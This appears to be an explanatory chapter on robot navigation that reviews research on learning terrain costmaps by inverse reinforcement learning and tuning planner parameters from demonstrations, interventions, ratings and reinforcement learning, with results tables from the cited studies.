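In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) trained such networks on a year of driving by 13 people, who took a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. The researchers cut the recordings, which covered more than 120 kilometres, into over 25,000 short routes. They then compared the networks with the hand-made costmap their own vehicles used, a stronger baseline than the obstacle-only planner at the mock village. With thresholds strict enough to reject every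 collision course in the test, the hand-made map also rejected 44 per cent of the routes people had driven, while the best network rejected 21 per cent. Another of the three networks rejected all of these routes, so the improvement depended on the network's design.

Tilting one LiDAR by only one degree created false obstacles in the hand-made map. On a miscalibrated dataset, that map rejected 97 per cent of drivable routes, while the network rejected 53 per cent. All of these figures come from recordings, and the cart did not drive itself with the learned costs.

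Using a network means losing the explicit list of terrain costs. After the worked step above, anyone can see that grass has 3.4 times the cost of road and can change that figure. A network still outputs a costmap, so an engineer who wants to know why the robot swerved can find the high-cost patch it avoided. But the network computes that patch's cost from thousands of weights, none of which stands for grass, so correcting it requires more training data or a manual override.

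A neural network can be only slightly more accurate than a weighted sum of terrain features. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, using drives by an all-terrain vehicle. The average distance from the human's path was 3.22 with obstacle heights alone, 1.85 with a weighted sum of LiDAR features and 1.79 with the best network. They report that the best network improved on the obstacle map by 44 per cent, but the weighted sum improved on it by 43 per cent. A second network, which lacked the function that kept the best network's costs within fixed bounds, did worse than the weighted sum.

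### Pricing uncertain ground

Triest and colleagues used networks for another reason, to estimate uncertainty. They trained 16 of them on the same hour of driving and measured how much the networks disagreed. Each network turns 12 LiDAR features per cell, such as slope, roughness and height above the ground, into a costmap 80 metres across.

The software combines the 16 costs for a cell according to a risk setting, ν (nu), between −1 and 1. At 0 it takes their mean. At positive values it takes the mean of only the highest costs, known in finance as conditional value at risk, and at negative values the mean of only the lowest. For example, if 12 networks assign a patch of tall grass a cost of 0.2 and four assign it 0.8, the mean is 0.35. At ν = 0.75 only the highest quarter counts, so the cost is 0.8, and at ν = −0.75 only the lowest quarter counts, so it is 0.2. If all 16 networks assign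 a trail a cost of 0.1, the result is 0.1 at every setting.

The team also replaced the slow planning step inside IRL with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a hand-written method that simulates many random sequences of speed and steering commands and gives more weight to the lower-cost ones. Training took 0.3 seconds per example, compared with 2.0 seconds for one earlier method, and the predicted routes no longer required a car-like vehicle to turn on the spot.

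MPPI then used the learned costmap to drive the vehicle over a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with slopes and tall grass. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres.

| Costmap | Interventions | Distance without help | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle heights only | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, bold (ν = −0.9) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
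| Learned, neutral (ν = 0) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, cautious (ν = 0.9) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The published claim of 57 per cent fewer interventions is the drop from 7 to 3, which uses the best of the three settings. With counts this low, and apparently one run per setting, the table supports "fewer" but not a precise percentage. The risk setting, ν, made no clear difference to interventions, but it did change the route. The vehicle went round grass about 25 centimetres high on the cautious setting and drove through taller patches on the bold one. Triest and colleagues leave open how to choose ν, so the design replaces many hand-set terrain costs with one hand-set number.

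It also weakens a safeguard. The Jackal's DWA planner rejects any path that collides, but this version of MPPI minimises the sum of the penalties along the path and the remaining distance to the goal. It treats an obstacle as ground with a very high penalty, so the vehicle avoids obstacles only as reliably as the networks assign them high penalties.

### When several prices fit the same drive

In the worked example, costs of 0.04 per metre for road and 0.136 for grass gave route A a probability of 0.60. Costs of 0.10 and 0.236 give it the same probability, because only the difference in cost between the two routes matters. The drive therefore fits both sets of costs equally well, but they can lead to different choices on another map. If the choice is between 20 metres of road and 7 metres of grass, a planner using the first set takes the road (0.80 against 0.95), and a planner using the second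 takes the grass (1.65 against 2.00).

This ambiguity is a general property of IRL, as *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes for robots that move among people. Maximum entropy determines how probable each route is, but it doesn't reveal the driver's reasons. Someone who hugs the right-hand verge may want to be near grass or may want to keep right, and the method can only learn a preference that engineers have supplied as a feature. More varied drives help. When Wigness and colleagues started the Husky from random weights, the best-rated strip was still on the grass instead of the road after three road-edge demonstrations, and a fourth corrected this. The problem is worse with neural networks. Triest and colleagues found that training could settle on "meaningfully different solutions" from the same data.

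The maximum-entropy method tolerates drivers' occasional mistakes because it models their choices as probabilities. If a driver takes the road eight times out of ten and the grass twice, the corrections stop when the model gives the road a probability of 0.8, and the planner still takes the road. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with an older approach that needed one set of costs to make the demonstrated route clearly better than any other, and struggled when the driving was imperfect. But if every driver avoids a gravel track that is in fact safe, the maximum-entropy method cannot distinguish the error from a preference, and it assigns gravel a high cost.

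The third weakness is that learned costs are unreliable for ground that appears in few or none of the recordings. A cell's features affect training only if the human drove there or the model predicted a visit. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their costmaps were blurred close to obstacles because people mostly drive down the middle of a path. A network still outputs a cost for ground missing from its training data, with no sign that the cost is a guess. It might, for instance, give still water the same cost as a smooth road. Comparing 16 networks exposes the error only if they disagree, and networks trained on the same hour of driving can all be wrong in the same direction.

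### Newer kinds of evidence

One response to ambiguity is to record what the human would not do. Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, trained a cost network for city pavements and parks on three hours of driving. Wherever its planned route differed from the human's, the software generated alternatives and an operator marked the unacceptable ones. For a simple weighted sum, their rule would amount to

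w_k ← w_k + η (α f_k(marked) + (1 − α) E[f_k] − f̃_k)

where f_k(marked) is the average feature count of the marked routes. Setting α to 0 gives the original correction. A larger α makes the ground on the marked routes dearer, even if the model would rarely have gone there. An operator can therefore teach a robot about a flower bed without driving through it.

Training with the marked routes cut interventions by roughly 70 per cent on courses of about 100 metres, compared with training the same system without them. On a 1.9-kilometre route absent from the training data, a Jackal needed one intervention, while another system with learned terrain preferences needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 kilometres. The planner was still a simple DWA-style one that compared 31 arcs by their learned cost and their distance to the goal. Every system in the comparison used the same hand-built obstacle-avoidance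 module. Zhang and colleagues still had to set the balance between terrain and progress by hand. The robot also has trouble getting out of dead ends because its costmap uses only the latest sensor readings.

The amount of driving needed varies widely. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) reports an off-road planner that learns preferences from as little as 5 to 10 minutes of driving. At the other extreme, a group at Texas A&M University and the Army Research Laboratory has moved to public GPS tracks and away from IRL. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) learned costmaps from satellite images and aerial LiDAR by passing errors back through a modified A*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) removed the planner from training. They argue that solving a planning problem at every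 step takes a lot of computation, and that IRL assumes a model of the demonstrator, which nobody has for tracks uploaded by strangers in unknown vehicles.

Their network learns from 1,130 kilometres of such tracks. It treats driven ground as passable and everything else as unknown, because most passable ground has never been driven on. A correction in the training loss accounts for passable cells among the unknown ones. Hand-set rules still have a weak influence, such as the rule that passability becomes doubtful at slopes of around 30 degrees.

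In field trials on seven routes, a Clearpath Warthog using this map drove paths within 5.5 per cent of the length of the human's, compared with 13.9 per cent for a planner limited to onboard sensors, and needed about 85 per cent fewer interventions. Part of that gain must come from simply having an overhead map. Neither this trial nor CRESTE's included a planner whose terrain costs an expert had carefully set by hand, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning the costs rather than setting them manually.

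All of these maps also assign a cell the same cost at any speed, although a slope that is safe at walking pace can tip a faster vehicle. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Alavilli, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the costmap. It first trains a low-level driving network by reinforcement learning, along with a second network that estimates how well the first will do on a given stretch of terrain. MPPI uses that estimate as its cost, so it favours ground that this particular driving network can handle.

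Over 64 simulated courses, violent vertical jolts fell from 387 with an ordinary MPPI planner to 23, and dangerously steep pitches fell from 84 to 12. The method has been tested only in simulation, and the network issues the steering and throttle commands in place of a hand-built planner. It also does not infer preferences from human routes. Engineers chose how much damage, jolting and progress should count in the reward, which brings back hand-set weights.

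## Can the settings be learned without a human teacher?

APPLD needs someone to drive each new course, and the robot ends up slow if that person drives cautiously. Reinforcement learning replaces the driver with trial and error. The software tries settings in simulation, receives a score for the robot's behaviour, and shifts towards settings that score well. *APPLR* (Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning from Reinforcement; Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2021) applied this to the Jackal and its DWA planner.

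### A setting as the action

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, a learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In APPLR, the action is θ, the same eight parameters that APPLD tunes, rather than the speed and turn rate used in most learned navigation. This makes the planner part of the learner's environment. The learner picks a setting, DWA drives with it for two seconds, and the learner observes the resulting state.

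The state has three parts:

s_t = (o_t, φ_t, θ_{t−1})

Here o_t is a laser scan of 720 distances, each capped at 2 metres, φ_t is the angle to a point 1 metre ahead on the global route, and θ_{t−1} is the previous setting. The previous setting probably helps indicate the robot's motion, because the state doesn't include its speed. A robot that was just limited to 1.5 metres per second may be moving much faster when it reaches a corner than one limited to 0.3.

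The learner looks for the parameter policy π that maximises the expected total of

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ (gamma), a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. APPLD picks a setting for the present context and ignores what follows. APPLR can accept a poor moment now for a better one later, such as slowing down before a turn.

For example, suppose the reward for each two-second step is the metres gained minus 1 for the time spent, and γ is 0.95. With a high speed limit, the robot gains 2 metres before a tight turn, overshoots, and gains only 0.2 metres in each of the next two steps. Its total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.95² × 0.8 ≈ −0.48. With a low limit, it gains 1 metre, takes the turn without overshooting, and gains 2 metres in each of the next two steps, for a total of 0 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 1.85. A learner that maximised only the first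 step's reward would choose the high limit, which gives 1 instead of 0.

### What the reward encourages

APPLR's actual reward has three terms, with weights c that the researchers choose:

R = c_f R_f + c_p R_p + c_c R_c

- R_f is −1 for every step before the robot reaches the goal, which encourages it to finish quickly.
- R_p is the distance that the robot has moved towards the goal. It gives the learner useful feedback long before the robot first completes a course.
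- R_c is −1/d, where d is the shortest distance in the laser scan. It discourages driving close to obstacles: the penalty is 1 at a distance of 1 metre and 5 at 20 centimetres.

Engineers therefore still do some hand-tuning, but they set three weights once instead of eight parameters for each kind of place. None of the terms rewards smooth driving.

DWA provides no useful gradients, so APPLR uses a learning algorithm that doesn't need to differentiate the planner. The algorithm, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), trains extra neural networks called critics to estimate Q(s, θ), the total reward expected after using setting θ in state s. Because a critic is a neural network, TD3 can differentiate it to find which small change to θ would raise the estimate, then adjust the policy network in that direction.

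The critics learn by moving their estimates towards a target:

y = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, θ′), Q₂(s′, θ′))

where s′ is the next state and θ′ is the policy's choice there. TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates because a policy that seeks high estimates tends to find the settings that a single critic overrates.

### Why choose only every two seconds?

Default DWA takes about 27 seconds on a typical training course. In that time APPLR chooses settings 13 or 14 times, while a network that issued a command every fifth of a second would make about 135 choices. Fewer choices make it easier to work out which one caused a good or bad result. Random experiments are also less dangerous, because the planner still rejects colliding paths when its settings are random, whereas a random command can drive the robot into a wall.

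Lu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning*, give another reason to change settings slowly. They worked with the timed elastic band planner (TEB), which adjusts a whole path and its timing together, and found that choosing settings once a second was better for learning than choosing them ten times a second. They explain that a setting can be judged only after the robot has driven the resulting path, and the robot covers too little of it in a tenth of a second. Tuning once a second raised the success rate from 70 to 84 per cent and cut the average time from 26.7 to 13.2 seconds. They later reached 98 per cent with a second round of tuning and a learned controller that corrects the planner's commands 50 times a second. With that controller, however, the planner no longer determines the robot's final commands.

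Changing the settings many times a second can also work. In *D3DWA*, Jooyandeh, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026) trained a network to choose DWA's cost weights and look-ahead time every tenth of a second. It reached the goal on all eight simulated courses, while the best of three fixed settings reached it on six. A version that couldn't change the look-ahead time also succeeded on six, which suggests that this parameter, which is not among the eight that APPLR tunes, is worth tuning. The task was easier than APPLR's in one respect, because the network had only 100 combinations to choose from. On a real robot, it completed all three courses, but it ran each only once.

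Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared learning parameters with learning commands more directly in *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*. They used TD3 and the same laser input to train two networks, one that chose DWA's parameters every second and one that issued commands every 0.2 seconds. The robot made three runs with each network on each of three physical courses. It completed all nine runs with the parameter network and four of nine with the command network. Because the networks differed in both what they chose and how often they chose it, the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

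### What APPLR gained

Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues used Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN), a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses that range from fairly open to barely passable. They trained on 250 courses and kept 50 for testing. Training ran on 500 processors for about six hours and collected 5 million samples. At two seconds per sample, that is about 116 days of driving, which would be impractical on a real robot.

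In their journal article, Xiao and colleagues averaged the results of three training runs. Failed attempts counted as 70 seconds.

| Courses | Default DWA | APPLR | Time saved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 training courses | 27.1 s | 20.8 s | 23.2% | 0.008 |
| 50 test courses | 26.3 s | 22.4 s | 14.8% | 0.053 |

The p-value for the test courses is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 5 per cent of the time if APPLR had no real advantage there. The original conference paper reported smaller savings, 11.8 per cent in training and 11.2 per cent in testing, so the benefit may vary considerably between training runs. In both papers, APPLR was significantly faster on 20 of the 50 test courses and significantly slower on 4.

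APPLR helped least on the hardest courses. Across all 300 courses, it was significantly faster on 58 per cent of the easiest third but only 31 per cent of the hardest third. Xu and colleagues suspect that DWA itself limits performance, and that very cluttered courses need a different planner rather than better settings.

APPLR then tested its simulation-trained policy on a real Jackal, on the cardboard-box course where the default settings had averaged 72.8 seconds (excluding one failed run) and APPLD 43.2. APPLR averaged 34.4 seconds over five runs, without a demonstration. In tight spaces, it moved less smoothly than APPLD, probably because the human driver had aimed for smoothness and the reward didn't include it.

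Results on four further physical courses were mixed. In a fairly open space, APPLR took 4.4 seconds against the default's 9.8. At the narrow gap, APPLR took 18.6 seconds, which was faster than the default but slower than the 12.5 seconds APPLD took after User 1's demonstration. On a course with a narrow corridor, APPLR was no faster than the default (57.5 seconds against 56.9), and in a long obstacle field it saved only about 6 seconds out of 109. Training without a teacher produced a good general policy, but human help still improved results in particular places.

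### Learning how finely to simulate

A planner also has to decide how precisely it simulates the robot's motion. Short time steps reveal collisions that long ones miss, but they take more computation. Decremental Dynamics Planning (DDP), a hand-built method that came second in the 2025 BARN competition, uses short steps for the near future and longer ones further ahead. Its schedule is fixed:

t_i = (i/N)^p × T

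With N = 20 steps, T = 2 seconds and p = 1.7, the first step lasts about 0.01 seconds and the last about 0.17.

*Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses TD3 to adjust this schedule while the robot drives. The learned policy sets the number of steps, the total look-ahead time and how quickly the steps lengthen, so the planner can simulate coarsely in the open and finely among obstacles. On 225 test courses with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, DWA's success rate rose from 86 per cent with the fixed schedule to 95 per cent with the learned one. The success rate of a complete navigation system built around the idea rose from 97 to 99 per cent.

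These rates overstate the systems' reliability, because the researchers ran each course 20 times and discarded the five best and five worst runs. A system could fail a quarter of its runs on a course and still score 100 per cent. In the harsher physical trials, DWA succeeded in two of eight runs with the learned schedule and in none with the fixed one. The complete system succeeded in all eight runs with either schedule, but the learned one cut its average time from 90 seconds to 65.

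### A vision-language model that outputs settings

APPLR's policy network starts from random weights and is trained only on BARN courses. APPLV, published in March 2026, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on a large collection of images and text. Robotics researchers often adapt such models to issue motion commands directly, but the results on wheeled robots are uneven. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) reports that these adapted models generalize better to new scenes and camera views than to new targets, a new order of commands or changes in the robot's own state. Lu and colleagues have APPLV output planner parameters instead of motion commands.

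The model receives a top-down map of 600 by 400 pixels, drawn by software, rather than a camera picture. The map has a grey background and shows obstacles from the laser scan in red, the global route in blue and a marker for the robot. A text prompt adds the robot's current speed and turn rate. A small added network, the regression head, converts the internal activity of the model's last four layers into parameter values, so the model doesn't reply in words. Another small network supplies information from earlier maps, so the output can reflect how the scene has been changing.

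The researchers built versions for four planners: DWA, TEB, DDP and MPPI, the sampling method that some off-road vehicles use with learned terrain costs. Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to copy settings from APPLR and from an expert's hand-written rules, such as which parameters to use at a given corridor width. If φ_i is the model's output for example i and φ_i* is the recorded setting, training minimises

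L = average of ‖φ_i − φ_i*‖²

For each planner, the researchers attempted each of 300 training courses 1,000 times and recorded a setting every half second. They kept only high-scoring runs on easy courses, accepted weaker ones on hard courses, and dropped about 90 per cent of the moments when the robot wasn't getting closer to its goal. That left roughly 30,000 examples per planner. This selection may help explain how the model could do better than the sources it copied, since the examples included relatively few of their mistakes.

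In the second stage, TD3 adjusted the model by trial and error, with a reward for progress and penalties for collisions, lost time and driving too close to obstacles. No human drove the robot in either stage, but APPLV still learned indirectly from a human through the expert's rules.

### Results on 300 new courses

The table gives success rates and average times for three runs on each of 300 simulated courses not used in training. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to propose parameters without any training for the task.

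| Planner | APPLR | Expert's rules | GPT-4o, untrained | APPLV, copying only | APPLV, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 73.2%, 27.4 s | 82.5%, 25.8 s | 81.0%, 31.3 s | 86.1%, 21.6 s | 87.2%, 18.7 s |
| MPPI | 78.5%, 24.7 s | 84.5%, 23.4 s | 85.2%, 22.0 s | 88.9%, 17.8 s | 89.7%, 16.8 s |
| TEB | 79.2%, 20.3 s | 86.6%, 19.1 s | 89.3%, 16.6 s | 90.0%, 17.6 s | 90.3%, 12.5 s |
| DDP | 85.4%, 15.7 s | 89.5%, 16.1 s | 92.5%, 16.2 s | 92.7%, 15.3 s | 94.3%, 13.6 s |

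APPLR, the only entry trained purely by reinforcement learning, has the lowest success rate with every planner. The expert's rules beat it by 4 to 9 percentage points. This comparison is more demanding than the original one, which tested APPLR against a single fixed setting.

The full APPLV beats the expert's rules by about 4 to 5 points. Most of that gain comes from the copying stage. Reinforcement learning then adds less than 2 points to the success rate but makes the robot faster. The speed gain is largest with TEB, where collisions also become more common. The choice of planner matters about as much as the choice of learning method. DDP with the expert's rules succeeds more often than DWA with the full APPLV.

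To test whether pre-training on images and text helps, the researchers trained a network of similar size from scratch on the same examples. Its success rate was 3 to 7 points lower than that of the copying-only APPLV with three planners. With TEB it was marginally higher, at 90.25 per cent against 90.00, but the network was slower. GPT-4o's results also suggest that general pre-training helps. Without any navigation examples, GPT-4o beat the expert's rules with every planner except DWA. It responded too slowly for the researchers to try it on a physical robot.

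### On a real robot, the planner decided the outcome

Lu and colleagues then tested a Jackal on two indoor courses, with three runs per course for each combination of planner and method. A run failed if the robot hadn't reached the goal within two minutes. The table shows successes out of six.

| Planner | APPLR | Expert's rules | Network from scratch | APPLV, copying only | APPLV, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
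| DWA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MPPI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| TEB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DDP | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Total of 24 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 15 |

The full APPLV succeeded 15 times and the rules 6 times, a clear difference even with so few runs. But 12 of the 15 successes came with MPPI and DDP. With DWA, which had succeeded on 87 per cent of the simulated runs, the robot reached the goal once in six attempts and covered 75 per cent of the distance on average. DWA's success in simulation therefore predicted its performance on these physical courses poorly.

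The researchers blame localisation, the robot's estimate of its own position. They used the standard ROS versions of DWA and TEB, which depend on a costmap and a global route planned over it. The software places obstacles on the map relative to the robot's estimated position, so a small error puts walls in the wrong place. If a wall appears 5 centimetres too far into a narrow gap, the inflation radius around it may make the gap look impassable, and the global planner finds no route. The researchers wrote their own versions of MPPI and DDP, which work mainly from the latest laser scan and store earlier routes, so a brief position error affects them less.

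This explanation is plausible, but the trials didn't isolate it, because the two pairs of planners also use different algorithms and code. Evidence from the Adaptive Dynamics Planning tests is mixed. In simulation, a variant of MPPI that used a costmap did far worse than one that used laser scans directly. But DWA also used laser scans directly in those tests, and it succeeded in only two of eight physical runs at best. DWA may be poorly suited to very tight courses, whatever the quality of its map.

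### Living with a slow model

APPLV takes 0.27 to 0.47 seconds to produce a setting, depending on the graphics card. In the physical trials, it ran on a separate server and took about 0.41 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 60 centimetres in that time, so if the model issued the motion commands itself, each command would be based on a view of the course from that far back.

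When a planner issues the commands, only its setting is out of date. At ROS's default rate of 20 commands a second, a local planner issues about eight commands while it waits for a new setting, each based on current sensor data. The delay matters little while the surroundings change slowly, but it matters more at the entrance to a corridor, where the planner may keep its open-space speed limit for almost half a second too long. The trials also relied on a data link between the robot and a server, which a robot working far from a building may not have.

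The same arrangement can work with much longer delays if the settings concern slower decisions. *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to adjust the weights and costmap of a planner for robots among people. The model took about 7 seconds to respond, while the planner needed 5 milliseconds per command. In a simulated hospital, the robot followed a doctor successfully in every run. Two systems in which the model chose the robot's next goal or direction never succeeded, although one responded in under 2 seconds. However, engineers had written the weights for each type of task into LISN's prompt, such as 2.0 on people when following someone, so the model had to recognise which type applied rather than work out the weights itself.

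## How do human corrections and ratings change the robot's behaviour?

At a narrow gap, the Jackal got better settings from one human demonstration than from APPLR's training in simulation. But a demonstration covers the whole course, including stretches where the planner already drives well. Someone watching the robot can limit the training to the places where it goes wrong, by briefly taking the joystick or by pressing a button when it drives badly.

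### A takeover becomes a new context

In *APPLI* (Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning from Interventions), Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) taught the Jackal from interventions, in which a person briefly takes over the driving. Type A interventions rescue a robot that is about to hit something or can't find a way forward. Type B interventions improve driving that works but is poor, such as crossing an open space too slowly. Almost any bystander will notice when a robot needs rescuing, but recognising the need for a Type B intervention takes more attention and some idea of what the robot could do better.

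To intervene, the person stops the robot, drives it back to where the trouble began, and then drives the stretch properly while the software records. Rewinding matters because the software searches for the planner settings that best match the recording. If the recording started with the robot wedged against a wall, the planner would learn how to get unstuck rather than how to avoid getting stuck. But rewinding makes each correction slower, and it assumes that the robot can get back. Wang and colleagues leave interventions without rewinding to future work.

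APPLD needed the CHAMP algorithm to cut a long drive into contexts. Here each takeover is short enough to count as one context, so the cutting is unnecessary. For takeover i, the software finds a setting θ_i with the same search as APPLD, in under an hour. A classifier then learns to recognise the places where the takeovers happened. When the robot drives alone, the rule is

θ = θ_i if the classifier is confident that the robot is in context i

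θ = the default otherwise

Four takeovers therefore give a library of five settings. APPLD has no such fallback.

For the physical trials, one of the researchers followed the Jackal through an obstacle course and took over four times. In two places DWA had found no feasible motion and had started to rotate on the spot and back up. In a third it drove too slowly through a fairly open area, and in a fourth it entered a narrow corridor jerkily. For comparison, the researchers also recorded drives through the stretches that the default handled well, which completed a demonstration of the full course. The search produced these settings, shown here for five of the eight parameters:

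| Setting | Top speed (m/s) | Forward speeds tried | Turn rates tried | Weight on obstacle cost | Inflation radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 6 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rescue 1 | 0.26 | 13 | 44 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rescue 2 | 0.22 | 13 | 31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Improvement 1 | 1.91 | 10 | 47 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Improvement 2 | 0.72 | 19 | 59 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Extra demonstration 1 | 0.37 | 9 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
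| Extra demonstration 2 | 0.31 | 17 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The settings learned from both rescues halve the top speed and make the planner search more finely, much like the corridor setting that APPLD learned in its maze. The setting learned from the first improvement nearly quadruples the top speed.

### Why less human input did better

The robot made five runs with each version on the training course and five on a course it had not seen. A run in which it got stuck counted as 200 seconds. The table gives mean times in seconds with standard deviations.

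| Course | Default | Rescues only | Rescues and improvements | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 134.0 ± 60.6 | 77.4 ± 2.8 | 70.6 ± 3.2 | 78.0 ± 2.7 |
| Unseen | 109.2 ± 50.8 | 71.0 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 62.0 ± 2.0 |

The rescues alone eliminated the failures and recovery manoeuvres on both courses. Adding the improvements saved another 7 seconds on the training course and 12 on the unseen one. In their journal article, Xiao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016 for the gain from rescues and one below a millionth for the further gain from improvements. The gain from rescues is larger but has the higher p-value because the default's times varied so widely.

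The version with the full demonstration learned from all four takeovers and the extra drives, but it was still slower on both courses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra drives did harm because the person drove more cautiously in those stretches than the default planner did. The learned settings fit this explanation, since both extra demonstrations led to a top speed well below the default's 0.50 metres per second in places where the default had been working. The search copies the driver's caution too, so a demonstration can help only where the human drives better than the planner. People tend to intervene in those places, but a full demonstration also covers the others, where it replaces a good setting with a more cautious one. A simulation study on the BARN courses found the same pattern.

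The p-values are limited evidence for two reasons. All the runs of a given version used the same person's recordings, so the small spread shows that the robot drives consistently with those recordings, but not that another person's takeovers would work as well. The unseen course was also a fairly easy test, since the researchers built it from similar kinds of places in a different order.

### Ratings instead of driving

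Some people don't want to take control of a moving robot, for fear of crashing it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *APPLE*, ask them only for evaluative feedback, a rating of what the robot is doing, such as "good job" or "bad job". (APPLE is Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning from Evaluative Feedback.)

A rating doesn't show what the robot should have done, so there is no human action for the planner to match. Instead, a neural network F learns to predict the rating e that a person would give if the planner used setting θ in state x:

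ê = F(x, θ)

With two possible ratings, 1 for good and 0 for bad, training minimises

loss = −e ln(ê) − (1 − e) ln(1 − ê)

If the network predicts a 0.9 chance of approval, the loss is about 0.1 if the person approves and 2.3 if they disapprove. After a disapproval, training lowers the predicted chance of approval for that setting in similar places.

In the discrete version of APPLE, the robot already has a library of settings. The network takes in the laser scan and the direction of the route and predicts a rating for each setting, and the robot uses the setting with the highest rating. At the mouth of a corridor, for example, the predictions might be 0.55 for the default, 0.80 for the first rescue setting and 0.10 for the fast open-space setting, so the robot would choose the rescue setting. APPLI would instead match the scan to the most similar takeover. Because APPLE chooses by how well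 a setting is likely to work, it can learn that a setting from one kind of place also suits another.

The continuous version needs no library. A second network, the policy π, proposes values for all eight parameters within fixed ranges, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of

−F(x, θ) + α ln π(θ | x)

where θ is a setting drawn from the policy. The first term favours settings with high predicted ratings. The second, with a weight α that the algorithm tunes itself, keeps the policy from settling on one answer too soon. As in APPLR, this needs no gradients from DWA.

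Neither version adds up future ratings, whereas APPLR adds up future rewards. Wang and colleagues assume that people already look ahead when they rate the robot. For example, someone who sees it racing towards a narrow exit will disapprove before it gets there.

The researchers tested both versions in simulation with an artificial rater that lacked this foresight. Its rating was v cos(g), where v is the robot's speed and g is the angle between its heading and the route, so going faster along the route always earned a higher rating. Both versions still did better than the default and APPLI on 50 unseen BARN courses. Three levels of rating worked clearly better than two, and finer scales helped only the continuous version. With unlimited levels, that version was significantly faster than APPLR on 29 per cent of the courses. But training used 2.5 million ratings at one per second, which would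 take a person 29 days without a break.

The physical trial was far smaller and used only the discrete version. Its library held the default and the four settings from APPLI's takeovers. One of the researchers followed the Jackal through ten runs in about 30 minutes, while the software collected two ratings a second and picked a random setting 30 per cent of the time. To reduce the work, the rater pressed a button only when the driving was bad, and the software counted silence as approval. Each system then made five runs per course (mean times in seconds):

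| Course | Default | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 143.1 ± 20.0 | 79.8 ± 8.1 | 75.2 ± 4.1 |
| Unseen | 150.5 ± 24.0 | 86.4 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 4.6 |

APPLE and APPLI both nearly halved the time taken with the default settings. APPLE was a few seconds faster than APPLI, but Xiao and colleagues state that this difference is not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the claim that a robot can learn from ratings to choose settings about as well as APPLI's classifier does, without anyone driving the robot.

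APPLE's results don't show that ratings can replace driving, because four of the five settings came from someone's driving. Wang and colleagues report that without a reasonably good library APPLE is "typically unable to learn", and suggest roughly hand-tuned driving modes as a substitute. Counting silence as approval is also risky outside a laboratory, because a rater who looks away for ten seconds while the robot is stuck is recorded as approving 20 times. The researchers leave for later work how few ratings are enough and how well the method works for people with different expertise and different ideas of good driving.

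### The cycle of learning

Xiao and colleagues then combined the four methods into what they call a cycle of learning. A robot starts with settings from simulation, learns from the people it meets, and takes what it learned back into simulation. They ran one full cycle on a Jackal, using the four physical courses where APPLR alone had given mixed results, with five runs for each entry in the table.

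The robot started with an APPLR policy called APPLR1. In Environment 1, a fairly open space, it drove at up to 2 metres per second, and the user saw nothing to correct. In Environment 2, it moved jerkily through the narrow gap, so User 1 gave a demonstration. With the settings that APPLD learned from this demonstration, the robot got stuck several times in the narrow corridor of Environment 3. User 2 took over, and APPLI added another context. In Environment 4, an obstacle field, the robot again drove poorly. User 3 rated its driving, and APPLE used the ratings to improve how the robot chose among the settings already in the library.

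| Environment | Default | APPLR1 | APPLD | APPLI | APPLE | APPLR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open space | 9.8 s | 4.4 s | | | | |
| 2. Narrow gap | 30.2 s | 18.6 s | 12.5 s | | | |
| 3. Narrow corridor | 56.9 s | 57.5 s | 38.1 s | 37.0 s | | |
| 4. Obstacle field | 109.2 s | 103.4 s | 90.6 s | 88.8 s | 76.4 s | 81.6 s |

The newest method was significantly faster than the runner-up in every environment except the third. There the takeover saved 1.1 seconds, but a gap that large would appear almost half the time even if the takeover made no difference (p = 0.45). The researchers suspect the corridor was so tight that APPLI's new setting also performed poorly in it.

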